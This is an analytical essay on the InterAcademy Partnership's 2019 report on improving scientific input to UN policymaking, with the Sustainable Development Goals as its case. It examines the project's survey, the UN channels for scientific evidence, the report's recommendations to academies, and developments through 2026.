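# The InterAcademy Partnership's 2019 Report on Scientific Input to Global Policymaking

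## What the report is and how it was made

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Improving Scientific Input to Global Policymaking* (2019) is a report on how scientific evidence reaches the United Nations and why much of it does not. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a worldwide network of science, engineering and medical academies, published it in May 2019 at the end of a three-year project. The report uses the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets that governments set themselves for 2030, as its worked example. IAP surveyed academies, sent scientists into UN meetings to see how much they could achieve there, and held four regional workshops. It made 29 recommendations, including that the UN reconsider setting up a standing science advisory body.

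### Academies and their network

An academy in this sense is a body of leading scientists whose existing members elect new ones on merit, typically for life. The oldest are more than 350 years old. Besides honouring achievement, many advise their governments. Their success is mixed, which IAP attributes partly to differences in staff, money and members' commitment. Young academies do similar work for researchers early in their careers, and their members serve for only a few years. The Global Young Academy, for example, has up to 200 members, who join in the first three to ten years of their research careers and serve five-year terms. By 2019 there were also 37 national young academies, 13 of them in Africa, where their number was growing fastest.

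The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) was new when the project began. In the August 2016 press release that launched the project, it described itself as the product of a merger between three older networks: the InterAcademy Council, the Global Network of Science Academies and the InterAcademy Medical Panel. The merger had taken three years of discussion, and in the *IAP Annual Report 2016* the leadership counted the new policymaking project among the merger's first benefits. IAP had 136 member academies in 2016, over 140 by 2019 and, more recently, "some 150" (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). Four regional networks, for Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe, run their own projects under IAP.

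### The goals and their review cycle

UN member states adopted the SDGs in 2015, and they took effect on 1 January 2016. The 17 goals cover matters such as hunger, health, schooling and climate. They are divided into 169 targets, with 232 indicators for measuring progress. When the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) published its report, over a third of the indicators were in what the UN calls "Tier III", meaning that nobody had yet developed and tested an agreed method for measuring them. Missing data also made progress harder to measure. IAP cites an estimate that even for the mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), only 57% of the targets could be evaluated quantitatively.

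The UN Sustainable Development Goals are not legally binding. The UN expects each government to include them in its national plans and review its own progress. IAP bases much of its case for involving scientists on this weakness. It argues that although no court can hold governments to their promises, independent experts can at least check what governments claim to have done.

Governments assess their own progress on the 17 goals, and their findings feed into regional reviews. These go to the High-Level Political Forum, which meets every July in New York. In most years ministers attend and review a handful of the goals at a time. Every fourth year the forum also holds a meeting of heads of state and government. A country can report to the forum in a Voluntary National Review, which its government prepares. Twenty-two countries did so in 2016, 43 in 2017 and 46 in 2018, and 51 had committed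 to do so in 2019.

The InterAcademy Partnership (2019) released the report in New York on 14 and 15 May, at the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation. IAP timed the release around the first review by heads of state, due in September 2019. In an article for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), three of the project's leaders called that summit a critical moment, since world leaders would also use it to set the course of the next review phase. Academies had only four months to act on the advice before the summit. The project's leaders seem to have known this was short, because they added that "at the very least", scientists would be better placed to serve the next set of global goals, on which IAP expected negotiations to begin by 2027.

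### The project

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the work. IAP carried it out in partnership with the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton. Robbert Dijkgraaf was both president of IAP and director of the institute. A working group of 11 scientists from ten countries ran the project. Its chairs were Eva Alisic, a former co-chair of the Global Young Academy, and Jinghai Li, then vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to *The IAP project Improving Scientific Input to Global Policymaking* (Alisic, 2019), the members came from IAP's academies, with nominations from the Global Young Academy and the International Science Council, the main international body for scientific organisations.

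The group met four times, in New York in August 2016, Paris in February 2017, Beijing in November 2017 and Bern in September 2018. Guests briefed it at each meeting. In Paris they included Peter Gluckman, the chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, and the head of natural sciences at UNESCO. In Bern they included an official of the UN's regional commission for Europe and Peter Messerli, who was co-chairing the team of scientists drafting the UN's own assessment of progress on the goals.

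The InterAcademy Partnership gave the working group three aims:

- to review how scientific advice on the SDGs was organised worldwide, and where it was strong or weak;
- to strengthen the capacity of scientists, and of academies in particular, to give such advice;
- to get the various providers of advice talking and working together, and so develop a framework for a better link between science and policy.

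The last two of these three aims are campaign goals rather than research aims, so the people who described how academies dealt with the UN were also trying to change it. The working group was open about this, calling the project "experimental in nature" and "as much about process as product".

The report's subject was global policymaking as a whole, but IAP said it focused on the SDGs because every UN member had adopted them, they were spelled out in detail, and no other global agenda for the years to 2030 had the same standing. Dijkgraaf added at the launch that they were "high-impact, high-stakes". They were also a practical choice, because the UN had set up new mechanisms for them that gave scientists more entry points than before. The emphasis shifted slightly over time. The project's subtitle in 2016 was "Strategies for Attaining the Sustainable Development Goals"; by 2019 it was "with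 a focus on the UN Sustainable Development Goals", which makes the goals look more like a case study.

The SDGs are limited as a case study because they are voluntary, they involve nearly every ministry, and governments carry them out at home. Climate change and biodiversity each have a standing intergovernmental panel that assesses the research for governments. The project's handbook for members, the InterAcademy Partnership's *A Guide for Merit-Based Academies*, mentions those panels only for completeness. The difficulties that academies had with the SDGs may therefore be a poor guide to how scientists fare in climate policy, but they are a better guide to fields that have no such panel.

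### The survey and the guide

A survey of academies guided the project. In the autumn and winter of 2016–17, the secretariat of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) sent questionnaires to IAP's science and medical academies, members of an international council of engineering academies, and young academies, then followed up with several of them by telephone or Skype (InterAcademy Partnership, 2017). It used the questionnaire, IAP's *Scientific Input to Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, to ask each academy how far it engaged with the goals and tried to influence how governments carried them out, which goals it thought deserved particular attention, what it planned for the next 12 to 18 months, and how much policy advice it gave at local, national and wider levels.

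IAP's own publications disagree on how many replied. The 2019 report has 85 academies, made up of 40% of IAP's membership and 85% of the national young academies. The project's survey page has 88 out of approximately 150. Two sets of slides point to the likely reason. An early one, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Improving Scientific Input to Global Policymaking*, lists 54 senior academies, 30 young ones and the Global Young Academy, which makes 85. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Summary of the senior and young academies' survey* has 57 senior academies and the same 31 others, which makes 88. Three late replies would explain the gap, with the final report keeping the older count. (Fifty-four is also 40% of the 136 members that IAP had in 2016.)

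The difference of three hardly matters compared with which academies did not respond. About 60% of IAP's members did not reply, compared with 15% of the national young academies, so young academies supplied more than a third of the replies. Academies with no interest in the SDGs also had the least reason to complete a survey about them. The survey summary limits its headline finding to "most academies who responded", and the other results need the same qualification.

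Most respondents saw a role for themselves in supporting the SDGs, and most said they already gave advice, above all to their own governments. Their knowledge of how those governments planned to carry out the goals was limited. Some felt unrecognised or underused and reported that ministries rarely approached them. Academies said they were held back by a lack of money and staff, and by not knowing how, where or with whom to engage. They also saw little connection between their governments' national priorities and the international commitments those governments had signed. The 2019 report gives these results as "limited", "some" or "the majority", without counts, so a reader cannot tell how many academies "some" means.

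The slide's answer on how academies measure the impact of their work begins "Many don't!" Malaysia's academy was an exception and had a special committee to track what share of its recommendations the government took up. If few academies check whether anyone uses their advice, their statements that they play an advisory role are evidence that they give advice, but little evidence that it has influence. In an earlier article for IISD, the project team wrote that academies tend to choose themes based on their members' interests rather than policymakers' priorities. Academies may therefore be partly responsible for the underuse they complained of.

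Survey respondents had asked for a guide to the UN system, so the IAP working group wrote one. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's project page, *Improving Scientific Input to Global Policymaking*, the survey results came out in August 2017, followed by a searchable database of academy publications and then the guide on 6 December. IISD (2017) described the guide as a 20-page attempt to "demystify" the structures behind the SDGs. It explains what the SDGs are and why academies should care about them, then uses two diagrams to show how the UN and a typical government handle them and where scientists can contribute.

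The OECD reprinted a slightly revised version of the UN diagram in its 2018 outlook on science and innovation, which is good evidence that someone outside the academies found it useful. The InterAcademy Partnership offers only "anecdotal evidence" that the academies themselves received the guide well. The guide also addressed only one of several complaints. It helps an academy that does not know where to go, but it does not provide staff or money or give a ministry a new reason to call. It also does much more for academies that are interested than for those that are inert, and Alisic's slides from April 2019 put the survey results under the heading "Interest & Inertia".

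### How much weight the evidence bears

The survey was modest, and Alisic calls it "exploratory" in *The IAP project "Improving scientific input to global policymaking"*. The evidence that followed is similarly modest. To show that the project made a difference, the InterAcademy Partnership quotes academies that called it "a bit of a wake-up call". To show what scientists gained from attending UN meetings, it reports what they said afterwards. Officers of the academies concerned signed the national case studies, and several of the entries under "Impact" describe hopes. In its entry, the Academy of Science of South Africa says that both of its exercises were still being planned.

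IAP had no comparison for these impressions, because it did not repeat the survey at the end of the project or compare the academies that took part with similar ones that did not. Academies may well have known more about the SDGs in 2019 than in 2016, but presumably so did everyone else who worked near government, and the design cannot separate the project's effect from that of three more years of publicity for the goals. Policymakers spoke at the project's meetings and workshops, but the survey did not question ministries, so the finding that governments rarely turn to academies comes from the academies themselves.

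Academies produced this report about academies, and all five reviewers whom IAP thanks came from either the academy world or the UN processes the report examines. William Colglazier had co-chaired the ten-member group that guides the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism, its arrangement for applying science and technology to the goals. Paulo Gadelha was a member of that group. Shantanu Mukherjee was chief of policy and analysis in the UN's sustainable development division. Colglazier had also briefed the working group at its first meeting, and both he and Mukherjee had reviewed the 2017 guide. Reviewers with these backgrounds are very good at catching errors about how a committee works, but they are less likely to ask whether the committee is worth a scientist's time.

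The report is, however, unusually candid for a document of its type. The working group records that it approached one UN commission several times "with little traction", and that its dealings with IAP's own regional networks and national academies had been "limited and variable". The early slide deck is blunter, listing common criticisms of national academies, including that they arrive late, write reports too technical for their readers, and have "too much hubris and too many politics between them". An organisation that wants to please its funder and its members gains little by publishing such things, so the accounts of failure deserve more trust than the accounts of success.

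The report's remedies call for more caution than its account of the failures, because IAP would benefit from each remedy. IAP recommends that the UN draw on academies more, that funders pay for closer contact between scientists and policymakers, and that any new advisory body use existing networks, including IAP. It may be right on each point.

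## How scientific evidence reaches the UN, and where it is lost

### Knowledge that nobody uses

Academies had already done a lot of work relevant to the SDGs. The InterAcademy Partnership's database of their recent reports, searchable by goal, country and region, held 424 entries by 2019. IAP's regional breakdown lists 167 reports from Europe, 116 from the Americas, 59 from Asia and 57 from Africa, which leaves 25 unaccounted for. Academies had written most about health and least about poverty, the first SDG.

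IAP gives three reasons why so much existing knowledge goes unused. Some of it is older than the goals, some was produced without the goals in mind and so doesn't address the questions policymakers are asking, and some never reaches the people who could use it. IAP attributes all this to the way scientists work. They rarely plan projects with the intended users, and the two groups have few places to meet.

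A database mainly helps with reach. A development agency can use it to find which countries have experts on a subject, but it doesn't help when older studies don't address a new question. It also has to be where policymakers will look. Several UN bodies were interested in linking it to their online platforms, but one obvious candidate, the platform of the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism, had stalled for lack of money.

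In its list of reasons, IAP assumes that a policymaker who received the right study in time would use it, and leaves out cases where a government received and understood the evidence but set it aside. In *Advancing sustainable, inclusive, science- and evidence-based solutions for the 2030 Agenda* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that even a robust link between science and policy is not enough, because policy preferences, vested interests and worries about jobs can all get in the way.

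IAP concentrated on six channels for getting evidence on the goals to the UN. They work roughly as follows.

| Channel | Who puts evidence in | Who handles it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Major Group | Scientific and engineering organisations | The two international bodies that run the group | Position papers, statements, nominations of experts |
| Technology Facilitation Mechanism | Speakers and side-event organisers at its annual forum; a ten-member expert group | UN agencies and the forum's two co-chairs | A summary for the High-Level Political Forum |
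| Commission on Science and Technology for Development | Its UN secretariat, partly through reviews of national policy | Member states | Negotiated recommendations |
| Global Sustainable Development Report | Researchers, through published work and peer review | 15 independent scientists | An assessment every four years |
| UN regional commissions | Governments and invited speakers at annual regional forums | Commission staff and member states | Regional reports to the High-Level Political Forum |
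| Voluntary National Reviews | Whoever the government consults | The government | A national report to the High-Level Political Forum |

### The Science Major Group

The Science Major Group dates from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments recognised nine sectors of society as official participants in their talks on sustainable development. The International Science Council (ISC) and the World Federation of Engineering Organizations run it. They can attend intergovernmental meetings, see official documents, submit position papers and put forward experts. In 2018 they consulted IAP's working group on which scientists to nominate for the High-Level Political Forum, and the working group contributed to the position paper in the delegates' briefing pack.

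The group's weak point was its connection to scientists, many of whom, IAP found, did not know what it was for. This was true even among the ISC's members, which include many academies, so the group was apparently speaking for organisations that did not know it represented them. The group was weaker still at regional meetings, where women's groups, young people and non-governmental organisations all had a stronger voice.

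Input is also limited at the UN's end. In *Strengthening Science Advisory Processes within the UN General Assembly*, Espey and Casarin (2024) point out that the major groups contribute to the Assembly only when it invites them. They doubt that this and the Assembly's other, mostly ad hoc, sources of evidence give governments consistent information. They quote an interviewee from an earlier study by Espey, who complained that "the science dialogue is [still] in parallel" to the real one.

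The group is more active now. Megha Sud of the International Science Council (ISC) said in a 2025 statement on the group's behalf that it brings together more than 350 organisations. According to the ISC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than 30 ISC members contributed to a call for case studies for the 2025 High-Level Political Forum, and ten of the studies appeared in the final publication. ISC leaders also held around 25 meetings in New York with diplomats, UN bodies and partner organisations. In June 2026 the two organisers published *The Quiet Work of Transformation*, a position paper for that year's forum with case studies on water, energy and cities.

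These figures cover what scientists did and do not show that any government changed a decision. The Council still calls the use of evidence in global policy "uneven". It wants the UN to replace ad hoc consultation with structured, continuous engagement, which is close to what IAP asked for in 2019.

### The Technology Facilitation Mechanism

Governments created the Technology Facilitation Mechanism along with the SDGs. Its most visible part is an annual forum on science, technology and innovation. IAP attended the first three forums, from 2016 to 2018, and ran a side event on scientific input to policymaking in 2017. This gave it an advantage over ordinary participants because side-event organisers can send key messages to UN staff for possible inclusion in the co-chairs' summary, which goes to the High-Level Political Forum.

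IAP says it was "partly responsible" for two paragraphs of the 2017 summary. In paragraph 61, the co-chairs wrote that scientists must understand policymaking better, and that scientists young and old need incentives to support it. In paragraph 69, they wanted academies to take an active role in national science policy and asked the UN to strengthen its own links between science and policy.

This is one of the few results in IAP's report that a reader can trace from a meeting to a UN document, but it is a small one. Both paragraphs are about the role of scientists, and neither contains a finding about hunger, water or health. A co-chairs' summary also doesn't commit anyone to anything. In the latest such summary, the United Nations' *Multi-stakeholder forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), the co-chairs note that the views in it are not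 necessarily their own or those of governments.

In 2018 the forum had new co-chairs and a new expert group, and IAP noticed that the forum paid more attention to technology and innovation and less to science as such. Espey and Casarin's explanation is that many member states, notably the G77 group of developing countries, had asked it to focus on which technologies countries need, which they lack and how to transfer them. If that is right, academies were offering advice on evidence to governments that had come to talk about access to technology, and better side events would not have changed that.

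IAP puts more weight on funding. The UN gave the Mechanism no substantive funding, and the ten-member expert group, which changes every two years, had too little support. In 2017 the Mechanism's own inter-agency team counted 1,600 science and technology initiatives across 20 UN agencies, with 2,600 staff and a budget of $1 billion, but the Mechanism, which was meant to connect them, could not pay for its website.

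The forum has nevertheless kept growing. In May 2026 it had 65 side events, 38 of them online, and AI was one of its main subjects. The largest group of side-event organisers was the 40 universities, laboratories and scientific organisations, followed by 25 member states. The ministerial session had 34 speakers, significantly more than in earlier years. Scientists clearly have no trouble getting into the forum, but an academy that repeated IAP's exercise today would be competing with 64 other side events for a sentence in a 17-page summary.

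### The food study and the Commission

IAP's best example of evidence that arrived late is its own study of food and nutrition security and agriculture, a subject that touches 13 of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The four regional academy networks each answered the same ten core questions for their own part of the world, so that IAP could compare the answers and combine them in a global report. The European report came out in December 2017, the other three between February and May 2018, and the global synthesis later that year.

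The High-Level Political Forum reviewed the hunger goal in July 2017, five months before even the European report was ready. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development had dealt with food security earlier, about two years before the study was complete. Staff at that commission and at the UN's regional commission for Europe told IAP that the study would have received even more attention if it had come out in 2016 or early 2017. A study that misses its slot in the review schedule may have to wait for the next cycle.

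The timing was partly avoidable, since the UN publishes the review schedule in advance. But an academy network that waits for the schedule before starting work has little time for four regional studies, peer review and a synthesis. IAP notes that scientists' technical studies can take 12 to 18 months. It suggests shorter reports might do as well, and says there is little evidence that long ones have more impact.

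Although the study was late, it got wide press coverage, and the UN's 2019 Global Sustainable Development Report received its synthesis as source material. IAP had found that the same evidence could also answer a question about climate change and farming, and the regional commission for Europe featured the study on that topic at its annual forum in March 2019. The project director lists vaguer impacts, namely better relations between academy networks, advice to policymakers at several levels, and more visibility for IAP, but he does not name a policy that changed.

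IAP approached the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development several times without success. The commission belongs to the UN's Economic and Social Council. Its members are governments, and they negotiate its recommendations on science policy. Staff of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) run its secretariat and review countries' science policies on request.

IAP partly blames the timing of the food study, but admits that timing does not explain why IAP failed to build lasting links. It also suggests that the UN's complexity and busy staff played a part. The Commission's design probably matters too. Governments that have to agree on a text have less use for an outside study than a panel of scientists would, unless one of the governments asked for it or the secretariat has already taken it up. IAP describes how the Commission's decisions are negotiated but does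 not connect this with its own failure.

The Commission still has a role in the system. Its chair reported to the science and technology forum in May 2026, and UNCTAD, which serves as the Commission's secretariat, now coordinates the Mechanism's inter-agency team jointly with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). An academy that cannot get a hearing at the Commission may therefore find it easier to meet UNCTAD through the forum.

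### The Global Sustainable Development Report

IAP had more success with the Global Sustainable Development Report. UN DESA had overseen three editions between 2014 and 2016. Governments then decided that independent scientists should write one every four years, in time for the summit of heads of state. These scientists assess existing assessments and do no new research. IAP's meetings with them and the UN officials who support them led to an invitation to review the 2019 edition alongside the two organisers of the Science Major Group. IAP also brought in members of the Global Young Academy.

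The arrangement probably worked because scientists were writing for other scientists to check, and IAP knew when its comments were due. However, Espey and Casarin question whether one report every four years allows regular exchange between scientists and governments. They also note that the report's mandate is tied to the SDGs and so is unclear after 2030.

The next edition will appear in September 2027 and is the last before that deadline. Guterres named 14 of its authors in September 2025 and added a fifteenth later, according to IISD's *UN Summarizes Stakeholder Inputs to GSDR 2027*. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Phoebe Koundouri Appointed Co-Chair of UN Independent Group of Scientists* records that Koundouri, one of the co-chairs, had already taken part in IAP-related activities.

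UN DESA asked the International Science Council (ISC) to coordinate the scientific review of the draft. The ISC's *Call for nominations* (2026) lists IAP as one of 12 partner organisations that may propose reviewers. Reviewers serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and were to have about a month, from early September 2026, to read some 150 pages. The process looks more orderly than in 2019 and less dependent on personal contacts. It also seems to give IAP a smaller role than before, although academies that belong to the ISC can nominate people directly.

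### Regions and countries

The UN has five regional commissions, for Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific, and Western Asia. Each holds a yearly forum where governments discuss their progress on the goals. In 2018 IAP negotiated places at these forums for small delegations of scientists. Many of the scientists were struck by how little anyone referred to evidence. One complained of sweeping statements such as "Agriculture is important. We need to invest in agriculture."

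At the forums for Europe and Western Asia, a senior scientist gave a keynote speech to the full meeting, and IAP's delegates heard more discussion of evidence than at the other forums. IAP takes this as a reason to have scientists speak at the forums. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on the impressions of a few visitors to five meetings. Organisers who invite a scientist to give a keynote may also be running forums where evidence already gets more attention.

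Commission officials were keen to have more contact with the academies. The Secretary-General had asked them to work more like think tanks, and they were looking for partners. Most of the hesitation came from the academies. IAP's regional networks take their direction almost entirely from their members, and some of their leaders were nervous about working regularly with the UN or criticising it. Delegates also doubted that their networks could keep up the contact.

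The ISC's regional offices are responsible for representing science at these forums. In 2019 the ISC had three, one each for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. In January 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Oman's government to set up a regional presence in Muscat, which could help at the Western Asian forum.

IAP found that hardly anyone checks what governments write in their Voluntary National Reviews. In some countries, civil society groups were dissatisfied enough to publish their own "shadow reports". Governments also tended to report on each goal separately, which hides cases where progress on one goal sets back another. They often relabelled programmes they already ran for other reasons as work towards the goals. IAP similarly relabels old academy reports in its database, but this does less harm because people don't read a catalogue as proof of progress.

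Few academies had taken part in a review. IAP suggests that the others had no contact with the ministry in charge, could not find out how it prepared the review, or lacked the staff to help. An academy can also fail to qualify even when its government wants it to take part. Brazil's government had set up a national commission for the SDGs with eight seats for civil society, and it encouraged the Brazilian Academy of Sciences to apply for one. The academy then found that it was ineligible because the seats were for networks of institutions and it, like any academy, was a network of individuals. It got in only when another scientific society gave up its seat, and it advised other academies to "force the doors open". By the time of IAP's report, the government had changed and the academy was trying to help keep the commission going.

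The National Academy of Sciences of Sri Lanka decided on its own initiative to examine the review that its government had presented to the UN in 2018, and asked its members for comments. IAP wants this sort of scrutiny, but it came after the government had reported, so it could influence only the next review. The academy expected to finish in March or April 2019. Its president said that the work was slow but that regular dialogue with government agencies had helped.

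By 2025, 190 countries had presented reviews, according to the United Nations. Guterres wrote that the reviews illustrate how governments have built links with science into their national plans. His source is the UN's database of the reviews, so he is relying on governments' descriptions of themselves. A 2024 agreement among member states is more promising. They agreed to improve the quality of their reviews by using accurate and comparable data more systematically and involving all relevant stakeholders. The agreement does not provide for an independent check, but an academy can cite it when asking a ministry for a place in the review process.

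### The climate and biodiversity panels

IAP names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES) in a single sentence, as the world's most prominent scientific assessment panels, but hardly analyses them. In an appendix on the future of academies, the working group adds only that academies are at best indirectly involved in nominating researchers to the major assessment bodies.

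This gap is serious because the IPCC and IPBES are the two cases where science has a firm place in the UN system. The UN's environment and weather agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. Espey and Casarin describe it as the first standing scientific body meant to inform a negotiation between governments, and they consider its assessments fundamental to the success of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. They also call it an anomaly. When they wrote, IPBES, which dates from 2010, was the only other scientific platform with a formal, standing connection to the Assembly's work. Many academics from the global South criticize the IPCC and want it to draw on oral histories and traditional practices as well as journal articles.

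A comparison with these panels would have helped IAP distinguish failures caused by academies' habits from those caused by the channels themselves. It might also have changed how IAP interpreted the food study. The IPCC's scientists knew from the start what governments wanted to find out, because their first task was to review the science of climate change, its likely effects and the possible responses, including what might go into a future climate convention. IAP's food scientists wrote their own ten questions and then had to look for a UN body that wanted the answers.

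## What the report asked of academies, and what followed

Although the report is about how evidence reaches the UN, about two-thirds of its 29 recommendations are advice from academies to academies. IAP addressed ten to itself, five to young academies, and four to its regional networks and their national members. It addressed another six to the UN system and its funders, and four to other scientists. One of the six under the UN's heading is really for scientists, because it is about how the two organisers of the Science Major Group should make the group more visible to their members.

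### What academies would do differently

The food study had missed the UN's review of the hunger goal, so the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) advised itself to "consider aligning" its large projects with the review timetable. This would mean choosing subjects that governments have already scheduled rather than those its members prefer. The recommendation applies only to IAP's own work, not to that of its regional networks, which wrote the regional parts of the food study.

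IAP asks both senior and young academies to act as "critical friends" of the Voluntary National Reviews, which means helping a government with evidence and also telling it where its review is weak. According to a checklist at the front of the report, an academy member should read the country's latest review and assess whether the right people took part, whether the evidence is accurate and whether anything important is missing. The member should then send this assessment to the official in charge and offer help with the next review. The official will find this criticism easier to accept, but also easier to ignore, than the shadow reports that civil society groups publish, because it is sent privately.

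IAP wants its regional networks to bring young academies into their main work. It argues that senior academies have a longer record of advising governments, while young ones are more flexible and more eager to change society. Scientists at IAP's regional workshops suggested ways to do this, such as joint working groups, seats on each other's boards, and taking a young scientist along to a senior colleague's meeting with a minister.

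The report also recommends short, non-technical summaries of IAP's publications, with contact details for the lead authors. This must be one of the cheapest items on the list, yet IAP makes it "subject to additional resourcing".

The working group's strongest recommendation was that IAP, which helps to fund its four regional networks, should demand evidence of their impact, and of their engagement with policymakers and the public, before paying them. IAP could enforce this by withholding money, whereas it can only ask its members to do most of the other things on the list. The sums are small, though. IAP's annual report for 2025 records $254,122 spent on the networks' programmes that year, or about $64,000 per network, and its financial summary doesn't mention any requirement for evidence. Networks with few staff would have the most trouble collecting the evidence and would also miss the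 money most.

The networks still report mainly what they do. In its 2025 highlights, the InterAcademy Partnership lists the networks' meetings, publications, grants and prizes under "work & impact", but no policy decision that changed as a result. It gave a better example in its 2024 highlights, where it reported that 50 members of the European Parliament had cited a statement on deep-sea mining by the European network in a letter to Norway's government. This shows that politicians used the statement, which is roughly the kind of evidence the working group had in mind.

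### Why IAP thought academies had to change

Much of the report's diagnosis came from four workshops that IAP held with its regional networks between May and September 2018. More than 180 members of senior and young academies took part, along with policymakers and staff of the International Science Council's regional offices. The policymakers asked scientists to respect policy timetables, write more clearly, make concise economic arguments and show what their work achieved. They also said governments should try harder to use evidence.

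Participants at each workshop drew up actions for the next year, the next three years and the period to 2030. The combined list is very mixed. Within a year, academies were to criticise their countries' national reviews constructively, and each regional network was to write to every head of government in its region to offer support. Individuals could promise to "live a greener life" or, by 2030, to "become the national minister for the SDGs".

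Most participants said the workshop had changed how they thought about the goals, but IAP admits that evidence of institutional change was "thus far limited". It was writing only eight to twelve months after the workshops, which is a short time for an organisation that has to consult its members. Some of the first-year actions were simple, though, such as naming a contact person for the goals. People who travel to a workshop on a subject are also likely to be the keenest in their academies, and they then had to persuade colleagues who had not attended.

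Such a plan can easily return to familiar work, as a note on the European workshop by the European Academies' Science Advisory Council, EASAC (2018), shows. EASAC, IAP's European network, was to circulate the plan among its members and the region's young academies, and IAP was to review it at its conference in April 2019. One of the main immediate actions was to plan publicity for IAP's food report. That was useful, but it promoted a study the academies had already done in the usual way.

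The working group wrote a discussion paper on academies in the 21st century for the same conference, looking for deeper causes, and printed it as an appendix to the report. Some academies had reported ageing, shrinking memberships and a sense of growing marginalisation. Academies now compete with many other sources of expertise, and the internet has made their meetings and journals less important. The working group also complained that many academies "expend an inordinate part of their energy in policing the entry gates", yet are poor at spotting influential thinkers before others do.

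Young scientists seem to agree. In an informal 2017 survey, few members of the Global Young Academy and national young academies considered senior academies fully fit for purpose. IAP gives no figures. The respondents may also judge senior academies more harshly than others would, because they have joined an alternative.

The working group offers EASAC, which won a Think Tank of the Year award in 2018, as a counterexample. It attributes EASAC's success to strong leadership, professional staff, committed members and attention to communication. The award came from the Public Affairs Awards Europe, so it is better evidence that EASAC communicates well than that its advice changes laws.

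### Three models of an academy

The discussion paper compares three ways of running an academy. These are the four features that matter most for policy advice.

| | Classical | Adapted | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To promote its fields and honour the most successful people in them | To promote knowledge and evidence-based decisions as a core part of its mission | To ensure that the most widely trusted knowledge informs decisions |
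| Selection | Existing members nominate and judge candidates on merit | Anyone may nominate, including the candidate; the academy judges research and service, and pays attention to diversity | Anyone who meets set criteria joins automatically, for example with a PhD and an h-index above 30 |
| Length of membership | Life, even for inactive members | Four to five years in a young academy; in a senior one, a vote until 70 or 75 and mostly honorary membership afterwards | As long as the member stays active |
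| Funding | Bequests, endowments, donations, subscriptions and some state subsidy | State subsidy for core work, contracts for requested studies, endowments for the academy's own projects | Public funds alone, or contracts alone |

The working group endorses none of the three. It says that few academies fit a single column and that every rule in the comparison exists in at least one academy, which it takes to show that "apparently successful variation exists". But it does not name those academies or compare their results, so a reader cannot tell whether, for example, ending lifetime votes makes an academy more useful to its government.

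The report recommends that academies select members more openly, create a path from young academies to senior ones, mix disciplines and revive their mission of public service. These recommendations all lean towards the adapted model, which makes them less neutral than the report's table.

The transformed model fits less well with the rest of the report. A researcher has an h-index of 30 after publishing 30 papers that have each been cited at least 30 times. This takes years and is much easier in some fields than in others, so a fixed threshold would tend to favour older scientists in heavily cited fields. Yet one of the report's 29 recommendations asks IAP to challenge the discipline-bound ways institutions assess and reward researchers.

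### Money, deadlines and independence

None of the 29 recommendations includes a cost estimate, a deadline or a measure of success. Several depend on new money. IAP's networks might maintain a database of experts for the UN "if resourced", and the Global Young Academy would have to raise funds before it could support regional groups of young academies. IAP acknowledges that greater involvement by academies will take more time and new funding.

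IAP asks academies to draw on the workshop lists, which have time limits, and says they could start on some of the actions at once. However, it describes the plans as voluntary and lets each academy pick the ideas it finds most practicable. Nobody can be shown to have failed under these terms, though a federation of independent academies probably couldn't have agreed on anything stricter.

Independence is a harder problem, because the whole case for academies as critics depends on it. The discussion paper argues that scientists who work on academy studies can think independently because they are unpaid, secure in their careers and already recognised. This argument is reasonable for individuals but weaker for the academy itself, which may need a state subsidy to pay its staff. All three models allow for public money, and the adapted academy, which makes policy advice part of its core mission,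 relies on the state for its core costs. The academies best organised to advise a government could therefore lose the most if they displease it.

Close cooperation creates a similar difficulty. Jordan's Royal Scientific Society sat on the committee that oversaw the country's ten-year development plan and helped develop the plan's performance indicators. The society should therefore know better than most whether the plan is working, but it is badly placed to criticise the indicators if they were poorly chosen.

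IAP also says that academies pressing for better national reviews will need the support of the international academy community. Yet some leaders of its regional networks were nervous about criticising even the UN, which has less power over them than their own governments do. IAP itself depends heavily on the Italian government, whose foreign ministry provided $746,879 of the roughly $820,000 that IAP's Trieste office received in 2025. There is no sign that this funding has softened anything IAP has published, but the report's recommendations contain no safeguards for an academy whose government dislikes its criticism.

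### What happened after 2019

The most direct effect IAP claims is that lessons from the project helped shape its own strategic plan for 2019 to 2021, although it does not say which lessons. Later developments can be documented, but it is harder to show that they resulted from the report.

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Harnessing Science, Engineering and Medicine (SEM) to Address Africa's Challenges* appeared in July 2019, two months after the global report. It came out of a separate three-year project, also funded by Carnegie, so it is a companion to the global report rather than a result of it. The project looked at how African academies could get evidence to the African Union as well as the UN. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's announcement, the project tried out ways to train early-career researchers in policy work and to connect African scientists abroad with academies at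 home.

IAP recommended expanding both efforts. It also urged African governments to honour their commitment to spend 1% of GDP on research, a more measurable demand than any in the global list. This is also a demand for science funding, and IAP's project page, *Harnessing SEM to Address Africa's Challenges*, gives sustained national investment in science and technology as the ultimate goal.

IAP launched the Africa report at a workshop on clean water held by the Academy of Science of South Africa. The academy had said in the global report that it planned to hold such a workshop, and that the idea followed conversations with government agencies and IAP's project team. This is some of the best evidence that the project influenced an academy, although the recommendations came too late to explain the workshop.

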